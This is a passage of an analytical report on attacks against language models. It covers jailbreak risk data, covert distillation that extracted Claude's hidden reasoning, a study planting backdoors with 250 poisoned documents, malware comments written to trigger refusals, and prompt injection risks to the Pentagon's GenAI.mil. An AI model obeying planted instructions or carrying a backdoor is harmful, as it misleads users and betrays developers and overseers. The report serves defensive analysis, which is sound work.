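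Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. The team removed skill from the risk score, to avoid comparing it with itself, and found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score. Differences in skill therefore account for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared). The number of techniques an account used was a similarly weak guide, with a correlation of 0.27.

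GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. The median was 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues argue that GTG-1002 stood out because its framework let Claude carry out long sequences of steps with little supervision. Among all the accounts, the best single sign of high risk was using Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network, which only 54 accounts did.

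The weak correlation may partly reflect how the accounts were chosen. Anthropic could study only accounts it had caught, and the team kept those with enough detail to analyse. If an account is investigated closely only when its user is highly skilled or its activity is very harmful, the data would include unskilled users who did a lot of harm but miss those who did little. Skill would then appear less closely related to harm than it is among all attackers.

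People's skill is also hard to judge from sessions in which the model does much of the work, and the risk score does not measure whether a jailbreak worked or how many tries it took. The study therefore supports the claim that less skilled people can do dangerous things with a model's help, but it can't show whether skilled people get past safeguards more often. It also does not compare state-linked accounts with other accounts.

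### Does sophistication show who is behind an attack?

In its September report, Anthropic concludes more broadly that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation." It argues that because AI now supplies much of the labour and expertise, state-backed attackers differ from others mainly in what they want.

AI could make sophistication weaker evidence of state involvement, even if states remain the most skilled attackers. In an invented example, governments run 100 of 1,000 hacking operations, and 80 of those 100 look sophisticated. Before AI, only 18 of the other 900 do, so an investigator who sees a sophisticated operation can be 82% sure that a government is behind it (80 of 98). If AI raises that 18 to 360, the state-run share of sophisticated-looking operations falls to 18% (80 of 440), although a state operation is still twice as likely to look sophisticated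 as any other.

The cases partly support Anthropic's claim. One hacktivist built tools and ran a campaign that would once have looked like the work of a team. In May 2026, Google reported the first case in which it believed someone had used AI to develop attack code for a previously unknown flaw. Criminals were planning to use the code. Criminals can also buy some of the skill needed to get past safeguards. Google found that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial models.

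But Anthropic says its report covers the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. Criminals selected this way will naturally resemble state spies. To show that sophistication no longer separates the two groups, Anthropic would need to compare ordinary cases from each and publish how often investigators mistook one for the other. GTG-20006 still looks unusual among these cases for its hotel Wi-Fi intrusions, software for three kinds of device and months of attention to Ukrainian targets.

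The claim also concerns how sophisticated the whole operation is, which is separate from how sophisticated the jailbreak is. State-linked operators' jailbreaks never looked especially advanced in the published cases, so those cases show no gap in jailbreaking skill for AI to close. In January 2025 the operators were copying prompts from the internet, and by 2026 they were mostly pretending to be security professionals.

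### What the public record misses

Developers choose which cases to publish, so the published cases are not a random sample, though the reports may still be accurate. Developers have reason to withhold detailed accounts of successful jailbreaks, which could help others copy them. They also have reason to publish failed attempts, which make the safeguards look good, and dramatic cases, which can advertise how capable a model is.

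Detection introduces a larger bias because an operation that sends few requests may never be noticed. The public record could therefore consist largely of big automated campaigns even if small, careful ones were more common.

Outside researchers find different cases, but they often rely on the operators' mistakes. Malbear discovered Operation Snowball because the attacker had left a working folder open to the internet. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found another DeepSeek-based operation after the attacker's own agent started a file server and exposed its files. The Hunt.io and ChatGPT cases also came from material the operators had left in public view. Teams that secure their files are much less likely to appear in these accounts, and may also be more careful with their prompts.

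Investigators can wrongly link an operation to a state or miss a state's involvement. Anthropic describes a long-running espionage operation, GTG-10007, whose Chinese-speaking operators included two undergraduates, one of whom was applying for an offensive hacking job at a security company. They collected material that matched state intelligence priorities and scanned foreign governments, but carried out hands-on intrusions only against victims in China. They could have been contractors, trainees or ambitious freelancers. No evidence links Operation Snowball to a state, but it may still have had state backing. Stolen credentials make attribution harder because requests made with them appear to come from the victim of the theft.

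This record contains no case of a state team using an original jailbreak, but that is only modest evidence that none has occurred. Such a team's requests might look like ordinary work, and the chatbot's developer might never connect the account with a government. The lack of cases is better evidence about what most state-linked operators have needed, since many got useful help by asking ordinary questions or telling a simple lie.

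Governments also have less reason than bounty hunters to spend months jailbreaking a public chatbot. They can run an open-weight model on their own computers, remove its refusal training and keep every prompt out of a developer's logs. A secret jailbreak for a public chatbot is worth the effort mainly when that chatbot can do something useful that the private model can't.

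## Attacks that draw on large resources

A government that wants to exploit or sabotage language models can spend money on things other than better prompts, such as thousands of fraudulent accounts, a network of websites or an informer inside an AI company. Some of these methods produce as many prompts as a large crowd of forum users, while others produce none. Companies and criminals can also use most of them, and one person with a laptop can use a few.

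### Distillation with the volume of a crowd

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a legitimate and widely used method, which developers often apply to their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to companies that do it covertly, through fake accounts and against its terms.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic accuses operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba of collecting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. The traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic considers fraudulent.

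Such a campaign first needs access to Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China. Proxy services open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or use access keys stolen from legitimate customers. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's main pool held nearly 5,000 accounts, which used disposable email addresses and routed traffic through home internet connections. When Anthropic banned these accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A company with this much money can treat bans that may stop an individual as a running cost.

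The operators added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. They then turned the saved reasoning into training examples for Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic tries to keep Claude's full reasoning from users, so the instruction was also a jailbreak.

On its busiest day, this campaign sent more exchanges than the 1.8 million attempts that almost 2,000 people made during the entire 2025 agent contest. That was close to the earlier estimate of a few million hostile prompts a day from all ChatGPT users. Each account sent about 850 exchanges that day, compared with roughly 3.6 prompts a day per weekly ChatGPT user. One organisation can therefore match the volume of a crowd, but this campaign repeated a fixed instruction 151 million times, with none of a crowd's variety. It could be counted as 151 million attempts or as one, depending on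 whether each repetition is counted separately.

Another lab, which Anthropic does not name, used large numbers of requests both to find a method and to exploit it. It sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the lab built a larger campaign on the techniques that had worked. Suppose 12 of 12,000 techniques worked, and the lab then sent a million requests, 90% of which succeeded. The success rate would be 0.1% in the first stage and 89% across both stages, so the overall rate would be a poor measure of how hard the method was to find.

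Anthropic gives totals for five companies, over periods of different lengths:

| Company | Period observed in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
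| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Other campaigns have been much smaller. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, mentions a case at Google that involved 100,000 queries. The Alibaba-linked accounts sent more than that in an average hour on their busiest day.

The number of accounts doesn't reliably indicate a campaign's size. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a June letter about Alibaba in which Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges from almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 exchanges a day per account, far below the later peak. The letter and the September report cover overlapping periods, so their totals can't be added together.

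### What a prompt count misses in distillation

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the replies for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers had written ordinary questions with no hostile purpose, so Anthropic can count such requests as part of an attack only after linking the accounts to Moonshot.

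Some companies distill models without sending any prompts of their own. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from vendors who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax reportedly set up a shell company to sell access to American models, and Anthropic believes MiniMax used it to collect customers' exchanges with those models.

No single developer sees all the traffic. The US National Security Agency, FBI and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned in a joint advisory that Chinese companies spread their requests over several routes to avoid detection at any one point. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists these routes as direct connections, cloud providers and resellers that automatically disguise who the user is.

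Developers can respond by making each successful attack less valuable. Claude now summarises its reasoning, so a stolen transcript is less useful for training. In expected-harm terms, this lowers h even if p stays the same. Strong safeguards can also drive an attacker to other models. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, gave up when the safeguards degraded the results, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. This account comes from Claude's developer and reflects well on its safeguards, but it is consistent with state-linked hackers' preference for less guarded models.

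### A company's campaign or a government's?

Anthropic is accusing a company, not reporting that the Chinese state directed the campaign. It attributes the activity to specific labs with high confidence, but it relies on its own records and has an interest in the outcome. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*, Anthropic's June letter also urged Congress to tighten export controls on chips and penalise companies caught distilling American models.

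Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September claim, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). China's commerce ministry had already rejected similar American accusations as groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson calls distillation a normal practice and adds that some US companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson's defense of distillation does not address the alleged fake accounts.

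Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, made a similar argument after the June letter. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes him as saying that Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic named SenseTime itself in September.

The US agencies come closest to alleging a role for the state. Their advisory says that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to the Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. But a government can know about a campaign without ordering or paying for it. The Pentagon also put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, which Alibaba is challenging in court. That listing does not show who ordered the distillation.

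One detail in Anthropic's report counts slightly against close state control. A user whom Anthropic considers likely affiliated with the Chinese military asked Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse surveillance footage of one person, including footage from cameras outside military sites. Moonshot forwarded the request to Claude, which is run by an American company. A government directing the scheme would probably have kept its own surveillance data out of it.

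Distillation on this scale has therefore been observed, if Anthropic's evidence is sound, and a large company can manage it without a state.

### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

An attacker who poisons training data does not need an account with the chatbot's developer. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

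The team tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger phrase. The model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger and work normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and a stretch of random words.

The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. They also varied the amount of clean text and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models. They measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output, or how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

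The attack worked on every size of model with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If an attacker needed 0.1% of the data, as was previously assumed, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

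Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. In one experiment, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In another, they poisoned the examples used for fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The trigger made the model comply with requests it would otherwise have refused. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the harmless ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

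The experiments by Souly and colleagues leave out much of what a real attacker would face. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives realistic safety training, though further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor. They also did not test complex behaviour, such as an agent that sabotages a particular task, or models above 13 billion parameters. The researchers added the poisoned documents to the data directly, whereas an outsider would have to get them past a developer's selection and filtering.

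An attacker could write 250 documents without a state's resources. Those resources matter more for getting the documents into the right dataset, for example by infiltrating a contractor that supplies fine-tuning examples. The experiment shows that a small number of documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, but it doesn't show that anyone has poisoned a commercial chatbot this way. Planting the documents involves no prompts to the chatbot, and using the backdoor later might take only one.

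### Does the Pravda network shape chatbot answers?

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots through their training data relies on volume. In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe in several languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on developing a multilingual model, summarises later investigations of the network, known as Pravda. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood the training data of language models than to reach human readers.

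The main evidence that this works comes from an audit by Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in which ten leading chatbots repeated false narratives from the network in about a third of their responses. That is a high rate, but the audit doesn't show that the chatbots learned these claims from the network's articles, because the same claims may also appear on many other websites. Many chatbots also search the web as they answer, so they can repeat a bad source that wasn't in their training data.

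Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in a small study for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Only 5% of the chatbot responses they collected repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to websites linked to the Kremlin. They suggest that chatbots cite such sites mainly when few reliable sources have covered the topic. On that account, the network benefits from gaps in reliable coverage and has not changed what the models learned.

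The choice of questions could explain much of the difference between 33% and 5%. An auditor who asks about obscure stories that only the network has promoted will get more false answers than one who asks about well-covered events. Repeating an audit does not identify the cause either. *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024) tested three chatbots on common Kremlin narratives in October 2023 and again in May 2024, but Google replaced the model behind its chatbot between the two tests. A change in the answers could have come from the new model, the search results or the training data. A cleaner test would compare two models whose training differs only in whether it includes the network's articles.

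The result of Souly and colleagues does not settle whether the network can make models repeat its false stories, even though it published 14,400 times as many articles as their 250 documents. Their trigger was a phrase chosen for the attack, so almost nothing in the clean text taught the model to respond to it differently. A false story about the war in Ukraine, however, competes with a large amount of accurate reporting. Developers can also exclude known sources from the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* describes excluding the network's sites and other domains under EU sanctions.

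The publishing campaign is well documented, but its effect on the models is still disputed. A private group could run a similar network if it could automate most of the writing. Counting hostile prompts would not detect such campaigns, because the people who receive the false answers asked honest questions.

### Break-ins through suppliers

A supply-chain attack targets a component or company that many others rely on. An AI product may depend on shared software libraries, a service that passes requests to different models, and access keys held by outside suppliers. If an attacker gains control of one of these, every organisation that trusts it may be exposed, even if no one has attacked the model's safeguards.

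The criminal cases in Anthropic's September report show that a break-in at one company can also expose its customers. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole some of their AI credentials from the victims' software suppliers. In another case, an attacker broke into a software company and took data from thousands of its customers. Anthropic also says that opportunistic attackers use prompt injection against the AI agent OpenClaw and against LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to models from different companies.

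One French-speaking member of this loose group used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. Most of that person's confirmed breaches began with credentials from this search or from a second collection of stolen developer credentials. Another attack went from one stolen developer key to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

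These attackers had infrastructure and extensive automation, but they did not need a government's support. A state could use the same methods to gather intelligence instead of demanding a ransom. Counting hostile prompts would be mostly misleading here, because the break-in may produce none on the victim's chatbot, and stolen keys disguise the source of any that follow.

### Stealing the model itself

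Stealing a model's weights is the most complete way around its developer's safeguards, because the thief can then use the model as freely as an open-weight one. This is difficult because the thief must get into a well-defended company and copy a very large set of files without being stopped.

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, divide potential thieves into five levels of capability:

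| Level | Typical attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
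| 5 | The most capable states on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The budgets rise a millionfold from the lowest level to the highest, and attackers at the higher levels also have capabilities that are hard to buy. A state agency can recruit spies, intercept communications and protect its staff from prosecution. The levels describe what an attacker could bring to an operation, not how often anyone attempts one, so they help to estimate p but not n.

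Such attacks do not always require a state, because an employee already has some of the access that an outside team would spend months trying to get. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

State-linked groups are also trying to break in from outside. The security company CrowdStrike estimates that Chinese hackers are linked to more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted attacks on technology companies (The Washington Times, 2026). CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and its estimate covers the whole technology sector, not just AI companies. Neither the indictment nor the estimate shows that anyone has copied a leading model's weights.

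If someone stole the model, the developer might count fewer hostile prompts, because the thief would no longer need the public chatbot. But the thief could generate millions more forbidden answers on computers that the developer can't monitor.

### Malware that tries to make a model refuse

Security analysts now use language models to read suspicious code, so the people who write that code can include text aimed at the model. In August 2026, the security company ESET described an attempt to do this by UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that has passed targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reports that UAC-0099 added a comment to a malicious script used in Ukraine. The comment asked for help with making a nuclear weapon and had no function in the program.

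ESET believes the comment was meant to trigger an AI system's safety mechanisms so that it would stop before analysing the rest of the script. The script was designed to download and install the group's own malware. Neither ESET nor Markovic reports whether the trick worked on any product. It might do little more than cause a delay if a refusal sends the file to a human analyst, but it could matter a good deal if the system treats an unfinished analysis as a clean result.

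This is indirect prompt injection, but UAC-0099 wanted a refusal, which most jailbreaks try to avoid. Making a chatbot more cautious could therefore make this attack easier. A classifier that blocks a whole file because of one alarming sentence is easier to trigger than one that can tell a request from a comment in someone else's code. ESET's Juraj Janosik recommends combining AI with other checks, such as running the program in isolation and watching what it does.

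Writing a one-line comment doesn't take a state's resources. The group used its resources to build the malware and get it onto Ukrainian computers. A count of flagged prompts might include the attack, but the security company would look like the attacker, because the log would show it sending a model a request about nuclear weapons and the model refusing. A developer that counted refusals as successes for its safeguards would count this one, even though the refusal was what the attacker wanted.

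## Who can reach military language models

Anyone with an email address can usually prompt a public chatbot within minutes. Prompting GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, requires a common access card (the identity card US military staff use to log in) and a connection to the Pentagon's unclassified network, as Lopez explains in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (2025). These conditions exclude almost everyone who sends hostile prompts to ChatGPT. An opponent who wants to influence GenAI.mil has to act through someone with access, or through the documents, software or training data its models depend on.

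### Users and models

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025, and it had 1.1 million unique users by early February (Breaking Defense, *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil*, 2026). The total was almost 1.7 million at the start of July (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). In September, more than 2 million people used it in one week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

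The September figure covers a single week, whereas the earlier ones cover everyone who had ever used the platform. Military Times put that total at just over 1.7 million at the end of August, so a few hundred thousand people must have joined within about three weeks, unless the Pentagon changed how it counted users. Two new models that arrived on 31 August may have attracted them.

Most GenAI.mil users seem to use it only occasionally. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) cites a Pentagon post from May that reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, or about 44 prompts per user in just over five months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that 1.5 million staff were using AI "every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). But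 at one prompt a day each, 1.3 million users would have sent 57 million prompts in about six weeks.

GenAI.mil opened with a version of Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government joined in August. Anthropic's Claude is absent because of a dispute over contract terms, which Vincent describes in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district judge ruled against the government in August, but an appeals court upheld the declaration on 25 September, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

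Staff use the platform for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Pentagon and OpenAI officials told the news site Nextgov that they do not want OpenAI's models used for combat, but some of the paperwork is closely tied to operations. Military Times reports that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a job that usually takes a much larger staff six to nine months. An opponent could learn a lot from such drafts, or do damage by slipping an error into one.

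### Impact Level 5 and the tests before launch

The Pentagon sorts cloud services by the sensitivity of the information they may hold. DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, describes four levels:

| Impact Level | Information the service may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Information approved for public release |
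| 4 | Controlled unclassified information |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information and national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to secret |

Controlled unclassified information is sensitive material that needs protection but is not classified. GenAI.mil is cleared for Level 5, so staff may enter such material but nothing classified. Navy guidance also bans entering personally identifiable information and protected health information. The clearance covers the cloud service and its handling of data, not how well ChatGPT Mil resists jailbreaks.

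Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) gives the fullest account of the tests a model must pass before it joins. The process took from February to the end of August for OpenAI's version, and a former defence official who had taken part in such tests called it arduous. DISA builds the environment, which includes finding computing power, keeping track of users and their permissions, and assembling the data the model will use. The National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways an attacker could break in and ways the model could break out. The official did not say how many weaknesses the NSA usually finds, or whether it tests the model against jailbreaks and hidden instructions as thoroughly as the surrounding network.

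### Stolen accounts and insiders

A common access card is a physical object, so it is harder to steal remotely than a password. An attacker would more practically infect the computer of someone who has already logged in and use that person's session. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches new Gemini based AI platform* reports that experts warn prompt injection could enable espionage if an attacker compromised an account or workstation. The platform keeps chat histories, files and long-running projects, so even a brief intrusion could expose months of work.

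A spy with access to GenAI.mil would have little use for a jailbreak. Anyone who wants help with malicious software can ask a public chatbot or run an open-weight model. The spy would mainly want GenAI.mil's data, and can get it by asking the same questions a logistics officer would ask.

Garrett Lee of Broadcom, a technology company that sells security products, gives a hypothetical example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. A model has access to maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment data and deployment plans, each properly protected. Someone asks which units will probably have trouble getting ready in the next two months, and the model combines the records into a list of weak points that none of them contained. A safeguard classifier trained to block requests about weapons or malware would be unlikely to stop such an ordinary question.

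Insiders can also cause harm without meaning to. In an opinion article, *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody argues that convenient chatbots will gradually make staff careless. He points to military enthusiasts who posted restricted documents on a forum for the video game War Thunder to win arguments about weapons. Cody cites no leak from GenAI.mil, and the forum users posted in public, which is much worse than typing into an approved system. He argues more convincingly that each new user, stored project and software connection gives an opponent another possible place to attack.

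Some of GenAI.mil's two million users have presumably tried to jailbreak it out of curiosity, as people do with public chatbots. They risk more than public users do, because their accounts are tied to their identities and their employer can discipline them. They also can't easily get a second identity card to return after a ban, whereas banned ChatGPT users can often open another account.

### Instructions hidden in documents and web pages

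Indirect prompt injection looks like the most practical route for an outsider, because staff who already have access bring the attacker's text into the model. GenAI.mil has several features that bring in outside text. According to CDO Magazine, users can upload files, have the model draw on their own documents, search the web and run longer research tasks. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* reports that the Pentagon expects staff who buy equipment to use Grok for market research. That work involves reading companies' websites and brochures, where an opponent can plant instructions by setting up a company or tampering with a real one's website.

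The Pentagon has partly separated its models from the live web. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that the Gemini version checks its answers against stored Google search results, and that some service members fear these results could corrupt the answers. ChatGPT Mil has an "Offline Search capability" that can take in new information over time, according to Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*. A stored copy makes it harder for an attacker to change a page after seeing how the model responds, but a malicious page that gets into the store could stay there until the next refresh.

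Marine Corps Times quotes several current and former officers who worry about attacks that use hidden instructions to manipulate a model. One of them, Liav Caspi, served in an Israeli military cyberwarfare unit and co-founded a security company. He compares a model that has read such instructions to a spy in the ranks. Caspi does not think anyone can fully prevent these attacks, so he advises limiting what the model can reach. The US Army has awarded contracts worth at least $11 million for Ask Sage, a tool that lets users choose which Army data a model can see. Caspi likens a successful attack on such a system to an insider locked in one room.

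The damage from a successful attack depends on what the model can read and do. Hidden instructions in a supplier's brochure could make a chatbot write a misleading summary, but they could do more harm through an agent that can change records or send messages. Staff had created more than 100,000 custom agents by June. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, is adding a tool that searches more than 50,000 policy documents, starting with Gemini. The Defense Standardization Program's *Demystifying GenAI mil for Standards Research* (2026) proposes linking the platform to the War Data Platform, which would let engineers ask about actual purchases and equipment failures but would also mean a successful attack could expose more than it does now.

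According to MeriTalk, the Army's recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, draws on a curated collection of approved procedures and system guidance. An outsider would have to get a false document into that collection, which is much harder than publishing a web page. However, the narrower collection also means the chatbot can answer far fewer questions.

An outsider attacking GenAI.mil would also know much less about the target than the contestants who hid instructions for agents in early 2026 knew about theirs. A foreign intelligence service would probably have to guess which file an officer will upload and what he will ask about it, and might never find out whether the attack worked.

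### Suppliers and training data

An opponent could also attack a company that supplies the platform and use its access or software updates to get inside. There is little evidence that anyone has tried this on a military language model. While discussing China's use of AI for attacks, Nicolas Chaillan, who founded Ask Sage and was once the US Air Force's chief software officer, told Marine Corps Times that "we see so many attacks coming after us" and that his company had stopped all of them. He gave no number and did not say whether the attackers went after the models or the company's ordinary computers. His claim can also cover only the attacks his company detected.

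Attackers could also reach a military model even more indirectly, through its training data. OpenAI has said that data on GenAI.mil stays inside the government environment and does not train its public or commercial models, according to Military Times. This keeps a soldier's prompt from turning up in someone else's answer, but it doesn't protect against poisoned text that entered a model's training data before the Pentagon received the model. If ChatGPT Mil shares its training with the public ChatGPT, an attacker could plant a backdoor in both without accessing a Pentagon computer. To use the backdoor in the military version, the attacker would still need to get the trigger phrase into its input, perhaps through a document.

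### Classified networks and Maven

Much less is publicly known about language models that handle classified information. Michael said in June that the Pentagon does secret and top secret work in an air-gapped cloud, which has no connection to other networks. Military Times describes the classified AI systems as separate from GenAI.mil and still in development and testing for combat operations.

Published accounts differ on where GenAI.mil runs. Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that it already operates at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which would include classified material. But the same article quotes Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, as saying that the department is still looking at higher classification levels. DISA's guide also has no Level 7. Edwards may have confused GenAI.mil with other Pentagon systems that run models from the same companies.

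The Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all national security systems, so some classified systems probably used Claude. The US military reportedly used AI extensively in Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran. Michael said that people still drew up the target lists "independent of AI", and that AI could advise on when to strike based on the weather and the positions of US and allied forces. He did not say whether a language model gave such advice.

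A false answer could do the most damage on the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to combine battlefield data and find targets. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, told a conference in November that his team builds tools on both Maven and GenAI.mil, but he did not say which language models Maven uses or what they can read.

An air gap would block most of the routes to GenAI.mil, but some would remain. A cleared insider could still misuse the system, and a backdoor in a model's weights would cross the gap with the model. Enemy text could also get in if intelligence analysts gave the model intercepted messages or captured documents. Hidden instructions in that text couldn't send files out of a network with no outside connection, but they could make the model leave something out of a summary, and the analyst might not notice.

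### Do public attacks work on the military versions?

Anyone can study public models related to those on GenAI.mil. If the public and military versions of ChatGPT share a weakness, an opponent could try thousands of hidden instructions on the public version, then place the one that works best in a document that Pentagon staff will probably upload. OpenAI might notice the practice attempts, but GenAI.mil's logs would contain only the final one, even if the attacker had needed thousands.

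Attacks can carry over between models, as those from the 2025 agent contest did when they were replayed on models from different companies. Two versions of one company's model usually have more in common than models from different companies.

An attack can stop working after a change to the model or its safeguards. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 stopped most of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues had used on earlier versions, and adding classifiers had a similar effect on the bounty prompts that Anthropic replayed.

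Nobody appears to have published a test of the same attacks on a public chatbot and its GenAI.mil version. A defence official told Nextgov that the Pentagon had engineered ChatGPT Mil to be separate from the commercial model. The official was explaining how to protect sensitive data, so this may mean a separate copy of the same model, which would keep most of its weaknesses. Several differences in configuration could matter, and some could make the military version easier to attack:

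| Possible difference | How it could stop a public attack | How it could help an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard classifiers | The Pentagon adds its own screening | Looser settings let staff ask about weapons |
| Updates | A new version breaks an old jailbreak | Fixes for the public version arrive late |
| Web search | The stored results leave out the attacker's page | A malicious page stays until the next refresh |
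| Access to data and tools | Strict permissions leave little to steal | Links to military databases leave more |

Late fixes may be the most serious of these risks. The developer of a public chatbot can block a jailbreak within a day, but ChatGPT Mil took more than six months to reach GenAI.mil. Later updates may be much faster, but the Pentagon has not said how long they take. If they lag by weeks, people testing jailbreaks on the public version could give an opponent a list of methods that still work on the military one.

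A shared jailbreak that a user has to type is of limited use to an outsider who can't log in. One that also works from inside a document is much more dangerous, because staff can give the model that document without knowing what it contains. Having three models limits the damage slightly, since an attack that works on Gemini may fail against Grok. The Pentagon could also switch off one model while its developer fixes it. But an attacker can choose to target the users of the weakest model.

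### The Pentagon's own tests

The Pentagon has tested language models with large groups, though mostly for failures other than jailbreaks. The best-documented exercise, part of its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming programme, concerns military medicine. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* reports that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence recruited more than 200 volunteers, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the military health system. The volunteers tested three well-known models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice.

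The organisers hid the models' names from participants to prevent bias and have not published them. Participants used fictional cases instead of real patient records. They reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, including some related to patients' demographics. The CDAO planned to use the results to build benchmark datasets for judging future products and to write a guide for other parts of the military that want to run similar exercises.

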